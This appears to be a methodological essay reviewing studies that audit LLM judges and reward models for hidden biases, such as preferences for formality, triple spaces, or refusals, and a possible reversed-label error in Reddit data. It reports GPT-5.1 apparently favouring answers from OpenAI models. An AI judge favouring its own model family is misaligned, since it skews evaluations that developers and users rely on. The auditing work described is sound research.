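The concreteness result is the most interesting of the five because the judges and people lean in opposite directions. According to the paper, LLM judges favour measurability and concreteness, while people value flexibility and uncertainty. Random voting cannot explain this reversal, since it can only weaken people's apparent preferences.

Given earlier results on human choices, "people prefer flexibility" goes beyond the evidence as a general claim. In Community Alignment, one of the three datasets pooled here, Movva and colleagues found a Δ of +17 points for actionable steps over abstract advice about mindset, and another +17 for traditional, cautious choices that respect authority. Both resemble the concrete end of the pooled feature, which people supposedly dislike. Perhaps the other two datasets outweigh Community Alignment, or perhaps the feature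 captures something narrower than its description.

In their summary of the fifth feature, Wedgwood and colleagues list personal growth among the things people value, but people's Δ for framing a situation as growth and resilience was negative. Like the judges, people tended to choose the answer about emotions, empathy or spirituality, though by a smaller margin.

Noise in the human votes might explain that smaller margin. If the judges' Δ win-rate were −28 points and people's −21, the two could have the same underlying preference, provided a quarter of the human votes were random. If the values were −10 and −3, 70% of the human votes would have to be random, which is not believable. The gap is 7 points in both cases, so the size of the two Δ win-rates matters as well as the gap between them.

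### GPT-5.1 and answers from OpenAI models

Wedgwood and colleagues also used the features to study self-enhancement bias, and found that GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. This evidence must come from LMArena and PRISM, because a single model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment. GPT-5.1 was mostly or entirely judging answers from earlier OpenAI models, so the result concerns bias toward a family of models.

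They then looked at the cases in which GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and the person did not. In about 25% of these, the feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active for the OpenAI answer, and they say this likely explains some of the discrepancy. That is reasonable, because GPT-5.1 will seem to favour its own family if OpenAI models refuse more often than their rivals and GPT-5.1 tolerates refusals more than people do.

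But the 25% is hard to interpret without a base rate. Four of the 32 features are active in a typical pair, so an average feature is active in 12.5% of pairs whatever the verdict, and a common one in more. The explanation also works only if the OpenAI model was the one that refused. Taken literally, a feature for fulfilling harmful requests that is active for the OpenAI answer means that the OpenAI model complied, which would make the discrepancy harder to explain, because GPT-5.1 is less favourable to such answers than people are.

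Even then, the effect looks too small to explain the 12 points. The 6-point gap in Δ means GPT-5.1 picks a refusal about 3 points more often than people do. If the OpenAI model had refused and its rival had complied in every pair, this would account for 3 of the 12 points. If that happened in a quarter of the pairs, it would account for less than 1. Refusals could matter more in these pairs than on average, but most of the 12 points probably have another source.

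That source need not be self-preference either, because OpenAI models may write in a way that every LLM judge rates highly. Comparing GPT-5.1 with Claude and Gemini on the same OpenAI answers would test this, but Wedgwood and colleagues don't report how often those two judges chose them. If both also chose them 12 points more often than people did, GPT-5.1 would have shown no special preference for OpenAI answers.

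### Legal and academic advice on Reddit

The gaps are much larger on the 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments, which only GPT-5.1 judged.

On legal questions, GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured what the paper calls bot responses that point to external resources, while Reddit users seemed to rate them highly. Two other features had a Δ about 16 points higher for GPT-5.1 than for Reddit users. One describes detailed advice that fits the user's situation and goes beyond telling them to contact the police. The other describes comments that clarify facts or formal legal and medical processes instead of suggesting self-help such as surveillance technology or lawsuits.

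In their abstract, Wedgwood and colleagues call this a bias against active steps such as calling the police and filing lawsuits. But the first of these two features may instead reflect GPT-5.1's preference for comments with more advice, since a comment that only says "call the police" is short and generic. The second feature contrasts formal legal processes with lawsuits, but a lawsuit is a formal legal process, so it is unclear what a judge that responds to this feature is rewarding.

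On academic questions, many of the features were proxies for wordiness and formality. GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal comments, while Reddit users seemed to favour concise and informal ones. Some of this may be a length effect that the linear control for word count does not remove.

All of these contrasts depend on the Reddit users' side of the comparison, and there is reason to doubt it.

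### Can agreement really be 30%?

GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit votes only about 30% of the time, far below chance. With so many pairs, the standard error is only half a percentage point, so sampling error can't explain the result. Wedgwood and colleagues take this as a sign that the model and the forums have different preferences, which makes large gaps more common.

Reddit votes are a messy measure of quality. The pairs come from SHP-2, an extension of the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP). According to Stanford's documentation for SHP, a comment's score is public while people are voting, and a high score attracts more votes. Both comments in a pair have received upvotes, so the "rejected" one was merely less popular, and the preferred one is not necessarily more accurate. Herding and near-ties add noise to the labels, which would push agreement towards 50%, not below it.

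To reach 30%, GPT-5.1 would have to favour, quite consistently, the replies that forum users vote down. That would be strange, because Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users across many forums favour concise advice that directly answers the question (Δ = +31 points) and disfavour brief replies without substance (−12). Such a reversal is still conceivable, since the same users like informal language (+7) and anecdotes or encouragement in place of concrete guidance (+10), and an LLM judge may well like neither.

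Other models agree with Reddit votes more often than not. In *RewardBench* (2024), two preference models agreed with SHP labels 64.3% and 77.9% of the time, though either may have seen such data in training. Stanford's models, which were trained on the votes, predicted them with 65% to 80% accuracy on individual forums. This shows that the votes are predictable, but not whether they favor better or worse replies, because a model trained on reversed labels would do equally well.

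The simplest alternative explanation is an error in the label column. In SHP and SHP-2, a label of 1 means comment A won and 0 means comment B won. In the appendix of Wedgwood and colleagues, the answers are numbered 0 and 1, and a label of 1 means answer 1 won. If somebody loaded comment A as answer 0 and comment B as answer 1 without changing the labels, every human preference would be reversed, and the true agreement would be an ordinary 70%.

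The finding about bots also suggests that the labels are reversed. SHP includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, to offset the advantage early comments get from being seen by more people. (One line in Stanford's list of rules gives the opposite order, but the rest of the documentation contradicts it.) Bots usually reply within moments of a post, so a bot's comment is nearly always the earlier one in its pair and can't be the winner. A strong human preference for bot comments is therefore nearly impossible if the labels are correct, but it is what reversed labels would produce.

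This evidence is circumstantial. Some bots reply later, and "bot responses" may refer to a style of comment instead of its author. The finding on academic advice is consistent with the labels being correct, since Reddit users elsewhere like informal comments. Their reported taste for links is harder to check against earlier work because Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured comments without external links or exact data (+7), but also ones that recommended books or resources (+6). A coding error still seems more likely than a judge that reliably prefers the less popular comment in two quite different forums.

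Reversed human labels would not affect GPT-5.1's own Δ win-rates, which are calculated without them. GPT-5.1 would still disfavour comments that point elsewhere and favour long, formal ones. Correcting the labels would change the sign of every human value, so each published difference would have to be recalculated. For example, if the reported Δ for one of the legal features were +8 points for GPT-5.1 and −8 for Reddit users, the correction would make both +8 and reduce the gap from 16 points to 0. If the reported values were +16 and 0, the gap would stay at 16.

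If the labels are correct, the gaps are real differences between GPT-5.1 and Reddit voters, but lawyers would have to judge whether GPT-5.1 is wrong about legal advice. The dataset contains every comment's score, so anyone with the audit table can check the labels in minutes by seeing whether the comment marked as preferred has more votes.

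## Testing a hypothesis, and other ways to generate one

On academic questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 tends to choose formal comments over casual ones. It may be rewarding formality itself, or it may be rewarding explanations, if people who write formally also explain more.

Suppose that a judge scores 200 answers, half of them formal. It gives every detailed answer an 8 and every vague one a 6, regardless of tone. If 80 of the formal answers and 30 of the informal ones are detailed, the formal answers average 7.6 and the informal ones 6.6. Formality then predicts one extra point, and it will do so on held-out answers too if the formal answers there are also more often detailed by the same margin. But rewriting the informal answers in formal English without changing their content would leave every score the same.

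Detail is part of what makes an answer good, but a property can also correlate with things that have little to do with quality. A judge that scores medical answers generously will seem to favour disclaimers, because those answers contain many of them. Pairwise verdicts are safer here, since both answers respond to the same prompt. The source model is a harder case. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues report that reward models are biased toward the styles of particular models. If a judge has such a bias, every property typical of the favoured model's answers will predict the judge's verdicts, including properties the judge ignores.

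An auditor who suspects a confounder can add it to the regression as a covariate, or drop the pairs that contain it. Movva and colleagues did both after finding that LMArena voters favoured sexual content, which might have been a side effect of the voters' dislike of refusals. The preference persisted when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature, and when they removed the 8.8% of pairs in which either answer was a refusal.

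Two models can also respond differently to the same pattern in their data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied BERT and RoBERTa, two text classifiers trained to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86). Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten such patterns and edited them out of the texts. The edits shifted BERT's predictions in the expected direction for nine patterns and RoBERTa's for six. RoBERTa did not rely on the patterns that signal contradiction, although both models had seen the same correlations.

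### Rewriting one property at a time

The direct test is to change the property and see whether the judge's output moves. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a reward model's bias toward a property $A$ as

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[R(x, y^{i}_{A=1}) - R(x, y^{i}_{A=0})\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, and $y^{i}_{A=1}$ and $y^{i}_{A=0}$ are two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they have the property. The formula averages the difference in reward over many answers and prompts. For a judge that chooses between texts, the corresponding measure is a win rate:

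$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\,J(x, y^{i}_{A=1}, y^{i}_{A=0}),$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge picks the version with the property, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. If order has no effect, a $J(A)$ of 0.6 corresponds to a Δ win-rate of 20 points, because moving the property from B to A raises A's chance from 40% to 60%.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give another definition of bias, which compares the average reward of naturally occurring answers with and without the property. They don't use it because answers with a rare property are hard to sample. It also doesn't remove confounders. If the 200 answers above all responded to the same prompt, the bias toward formality would be one point by this definition but zero when measured by rewriting. Regression on existing texts estimates something close to this second definition.

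A language model writes the new version, with instructions to make a minimal edit that adds the property, keep the length, style and tone roughly the same, and leave any existing mistakes alone. Wang and colleagues also discourage the search from proposing properties that would require major changes, and they use three rewriting models from different companies (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). When they tested the effect of falsely claiming to have just searched for information, one rewriter's edits raised the average reward by 2.68, but those of the other two raised it by only 0.19 and 0.67. An auditor who used only the rewriter that produced the 2.68 increase would have greatly overestimated the effect.

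They also checked the edits with GPT-5-mini, which found the intended property in more than 90% of the rewrites for 16 of 17 properties, and in 77% for the other. They also gave a language model pairs of originals and rewrites without saying what had changed, and it usually named the right property. This is reassuring, because a large side effect of the edits would often have misled the model.

### What a rewrite can get wrong

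Even so, some edits change more than one thing. In one example, a user asks how to sneak into a sold-out concert, and the original answer is a five-word refusal. The edit is supposed to add a description of common mistakes that lead to discovery. The new answer has 29 words and gives the user some useful hints. If the reward rises, the cause could be the extra length or the partial compliance.

To save money, Wang and colleagues generally used the original answer as the version without the property, so only the other version bears traces of the rewriter. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points to a remedy by Reber and co-authors called double-rewrite correction. The rewriter adds the property, then removes it from its own rewrite, and the researcher compares the two rewrites. Using originals can also dilute the effect, because some already have the property. For example, 33%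 of the originals already told conspiracy theorists that vigilance shows responsible scepticism.

He and colleagues use a stricter test. They take two answers that a reward model has ranked, add the feature that supposedly explains the ranking to the lower-ranked answer, and remove it from the higher-ranked one. The reward must rise in the first case and fall in the second. Explanations proposed by GPT-4o passed both parts only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. If any movement in the right direction counts as a pass, random movements would pass both parts 25% of the time. So an explanation that sounds plausible is weak evidence about what a reward model responds to in a particular pair.

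The auditor should show a pairwise judge every pair in both orders, because position bias has the most influence when two answers are nearly identical, as these versions are. With a pairwise judge, a high $J(A)$ can also exaggerate how much a property matters. Suppose that formality adds 0.4 to an answer's log-odds of winning. Between two versions of the same answer, the formal one wins 59.9% of the time, but against a rival that is 3 log-odds ahead, formality raises the answer's chance only from 4.7% to 6.9%. A judge might even use formality only to break ties. The formal version would then win almost every time in the rewriting test, although formality would decide few real comparisons. Having the judge compare each version with the answer's original rival shows how often the property changes a verdict.

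The test requires only about 800 rewritten answers to detect a win rate of 55% with 80% power, and about 200 to detect a win rate of 60%.

Some properties can be tested without a rewriter. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) put "GPT-4:" in front of an answer, or added a note that 92% of reviewers found it helpful, without changing the answer itself. In three open-weight judges, they also added a certain direction to the hidden states, which reproduced the biased scores on unedited answers. Subtracting it restored the original scores on edited ones. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. This shows that the direction can control the score, though Xu and colleagues don't claim that biased scores arise only through it.

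Some existing tests of LLM judges use a fixed list of edits. Zhou and colleagues tested twelve biases and found an overall susceptibility rate of 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2% for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude's rate for attractive formatting was 22.1%.

The hypotheses from the regressions about GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini are harder to test. Turning a refusal into an answer changes nearly every word, so no minimal edit exists. Concreteness is easier to test, and rewriting can separate the qualities that the feature's description combines. An auditor could write one version that adds a measurable step, another that appeals to tradition and a third that removes a hedge, then see which edits the judges reward.

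### A search built on the test

Wang and colleagues use rewriting both to find biases and to confirm them. They studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. They count a property as a bias if the reward model favors it ($R(A) > 0$) and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavors it ($J(A) < 0.5$).

The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, and had language models generate prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts. A language model then read several answers to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and proposed properties that might explain the order. To steer it towards undesirable properties, the researchers reversed the scores it saw, so that the answers with the highest reward appeared to be the worst and it looked for what they had in common.

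The search for each topic starts with 64 candidates. Each round tests the candidates by rewriting, drops the weakest, and keeps those closest to the Pareto frontier, where no other candidate has both a larger $R(A)$ and a smaller $J(A)$. A language model then writes four variations of each remaining candidate, which join the next round. After five rounds and 320 candidates, ten remain. The researchers test these again on new prompts with all three rewriters, and remove duplicates and any candidates that people would not find undesirable.

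This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues ran the final test on prompts the search had not used. They computed a p-value for each of the three rewriters and doubled the median, so a candidate can pass only if at least two rewriters show the effect. They also corrected for testing 17 candidates and set the threshold at 0.01. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge.

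In one of the failures, ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter, but Claude was indifferent, with a win rate of exactly 0.50. The definition misses this case because it only counts attributes that the judge disprefers. Zhou and colleagues' formula would count the phrase as a bias, since it is an irrelevant attribute that shifts the score.

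The definition is also awkward for auditing LLM judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the three judges the SAE study analysed, and it agrees with the other two about 82% of the time. If an audited judge and Claude both overrate a property, $J(A)$ is above 0.5 and the property doesn't meet the definition. Wang and colleagues note that their setup can look for properties that any one model favors and another disfavors. That is a safer description of what the setup would find in LLM judges. Their published results cover only reward models from the Skywork-V2 family.

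### Could embeddings have found the extra spaces?

The most surprising of the ten biases was a preference for triple spaces between words, which was found using questions about politics. Its discovery began with a typo in a single sampled answer. The figures below come from the small batches used during the search.

| Round | Property | Change in reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
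| 1 | repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | wider gaps than normal from word to word | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | three spaces in place of each single one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalized the first two properties, so a search that kept only rewarded candidates would have stopped there. They presumably survived because the judge penalized them so heavily. The preference for triple spaces later appeared in most of the conversational topics.

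An SAE trained on the sampled answers would almost certainly have missed it. None of the original answers contained triple spaces, so the SAE could not have learned a feature for them, and the regression would have had no such feature to select. The embedding might also barely change with spacing. An auditor could check this by embedding a few hundred answers with and without the extra spaces and seeing whether the differences point in the same direction. If they did, adding such pairs to the data would let the SAE learn the feature, but someone would already have to suspect that spacing matters to create the pairs.

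The language model succeeded because it could propose a property that no sampled answer had. Its proposals still depend partly on the samples. Wang and colleagues planted biases toward three formatting and phrasing habits in a reward model, and found that the initial proposals were most likely to include the planted one when some sampled answers had it and others lacked it. They ran only ten trials per condition, so the rates are rough. Later variations on the proposals can go beyond the samples, and a search with five rounds did better than one that generated all 320 candidates at the start, though each version was run only once.

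The two approaches miss different things. The language model reads a handful of answers at a time, while a regression can detect a weak pattern spread over 27,734 pairs. An auditor could combine them by asking a language model for variations on each selected feature and testing those by rewriting. Wang and colleagues say their initial experiments with SAE features were less fruitful, but they give no figures and still consider the approach viable.

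Their results also show why an average over all prompts can mislead. On 512 varied prompts, the reward model favoured only one of seven kinds of formatting, bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A regression that pools every topic would combine these two results into one coefficient.

### Changing the labels instead of the answers

Movva and colleagues changed the votes instead of the answers, reversing the 1,000 LMArena votes on which the refusal feature was most active. The reward model's safety accuracy rose from 8.9%, well below chance, to 46.2%, so training on the original votes had made it prefer unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 random votes would weaken whatever the model learns from them and could hardly lift its accuracy above chance, so the feature must have picked out votes that caused the problem.

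This is causal evidence about the reward model, because only its training labels changed, but not about the voters. Swapping the winner and loser reverses every difference between the two answers at once. In these pairs, the refusing answer is probably also shorter and more apologetic, and it lacks the content the user asked for. The voters may have disliked any of these.

It is similarly unclear what the corrected reward model learned. It might now reward justified refusals, or it might reward apologies. A general preference for short answers is unlikely, because its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark held steady. Testing it on harmless requests that merely sound risky would show whether it now favours refusals everywhere.

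The voters' reasons matter less to someone who plans to train on the labels because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a property from preference data whether or not that property caused the choices. The same holds for an LLM judge's verdicts. A developer could train a small reward model on the verdicts, reverse those that a feature picks out, and measure what changes. This would show what a model learns from the verdicts, but finding out what the judge responds to is only possible by testing it on edited answers.

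### Other ways to generate hypotheses

Several other methods produce readable descriptions of an evaluator's preferences. They differ in their inputs and in which steps cost the most.

| Method | Input | Main cost | Likely gaps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse regression on embeddings | texts and verdicts | embeddings, plus a few descriptions | correctness, typography, anything that never varies | predicts the verdicts of people and three LLM judges |
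| Inverse Constitutional AI | texts and choices | a language model reads the pairs | weak patterns spread over many pairs | fewer significant preferences than WIMHF on human choices |
| Evolutionary search | prompts, answers and access to the evaluator | rewriting and a reference judge | biases that the reference judge shares | ten biases confirmed in one reward model |
| RewardExplainer | pairs ranked by a reward model | rewriting, then training an explainer | weak effects that one edited pair cannot show | 38–48% of explanations pass the two-way test |
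| Choice model | reasons stated by a judge | many comparisons per text | influences the judge does not mention | recovers planted features of cover letters |
| UNMASK | texts and labels | proposing patterns, editing texts | properties that code cannot detect | edits confirm patterns in two text classifiers |
| JudgeProfile | a judge's marks on 87 attributes | millions of calls per judge | anything not on the list | predicts about 82% of verdicts |

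Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and co-authors, is the closest alternative. A language model reads pairs of responses along with the evaluator's choices and proposes principles that would explain those choices. Movva and colleagues, who developed WIMHF, compared the two methods on choices made by humans rather than LLM judges. WIMHF found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the unsafe ones on LMArena, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed. Such a count can favour a method that finds several versions of one preference.

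The choice model of Arnaudo and colleagues, which is fitted to a judge's stated reasons, includes a formula for whether the judge mentions a feature at all. If two texts differ by $\Delta$ on feature $k$, the probability of a mention is

$$\sigma\big(\log(2\cosh\Delta) + \gamma_k\big),$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the judge's general readiness to mention that feature. With $\gamma_k = -2$, the judge mentions the feature 21% of the time when the texts are equal on it and 50% of the time when they differ by 2. The model can therefore allow for a judge that talks about grammar at every opportunity.

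Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 synthetic cover letters with 16 planted features. It recovered all 16, while asking a language model directly for the distinguishing features missed some and merged others. With $n$ texts and $d$ comparisons per text, the method needs $dn/2$ calls, so 200 letters with ten comparisons each take 1,000 calls. It suits many texts of one kind better than a typical audit table, in which most answers respond to different prompts and comparing them directly makes little sense.

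Arnaudo and colleagues also propose using the judge's reasons to audit its decisions. But a judge swayed by headings may give clarity as its reason. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tests for this by having five open judges rank the same documents and explain their rankings, with labels that are true, flipped, placebo or hidden. If changing a label changes the ranking but the explanation mentions only quality, the stated reason is not the real one. An SAE avoids this problem because it doesn't use the judge's explanations.

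UNMASK turns each hypothesis into a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A language model proposes patterns without seeing the labels, and the method keeps those associated with a label in both of two separate halves of the data. For the causal check, a language model edits the pattern out of a text, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different model confirms that the meaning is preserved. Using code removes much of the guesswork about whether a description fits a text. Code can find double spaces or count exclamation marks exactly, but it is little help in detecting empathy. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery and replication stages on RewardBench 2 and found some readable correlations. They did not apply the causal check there, and they did not test any LLM judges.

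Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 LLM judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. Each pair was shown in both orders, which took 8.7 million calls per judge, or 182.7 million in total. A logistic regression on a judge's attribute marks predicts its overall choice about 82% of the time. The 32 SAE features did much worse on other pairs, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66, but the two results measure different things. Several of the 87 attributes nearly restate that an answer is good, and the judge itself supplies the marks.

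The judge might therefore mark an answer as clearer because it already prefers that answer. Two judges that chose different winners still agreed about the attributes in 85.9% of comparisons, which suggests that this does not happen often. Agreement was much lower for some attributes close to overall quality, including factual accuracy (64.2%), so those marks may partly reflect the verdict. The list covers correctness, which embeddings largely miss, but it cannot reveal biases involving attributes it leaves out.

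### Comparisons that nobody has run

No published study compares any of these methods with sparse regression on embeddings for LLM judges. The closest comparisons use other data. HypotheSAEs beat its rivals at finding significant hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches, and WIMHF beat Inverse Constitutional AI on human choices. He et al. compared their trained explainer with GPT-4o and an older method, but only on reward models.

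The missing test could plant biases, as Wang and colleagues did. A researcher could take a judge's stored verdicts and choose a property, such as a closing question. From the pairs where only one answer has the property, the researcher would pick a random fifth and set their verdicts to favour that answer. Each method would then have the same budget to find the property, and the test could be repeated with properties that are rare or hard to put into words. Methods that query the judge would need a wrapper that applies the same rule to new answers. On the unaltered verdicts, where the judge's actual biases are unknown, the researcher could count how many of each method's hypotheses hold up when answers are rewritten to change the property, and divide that count by the method's cost.
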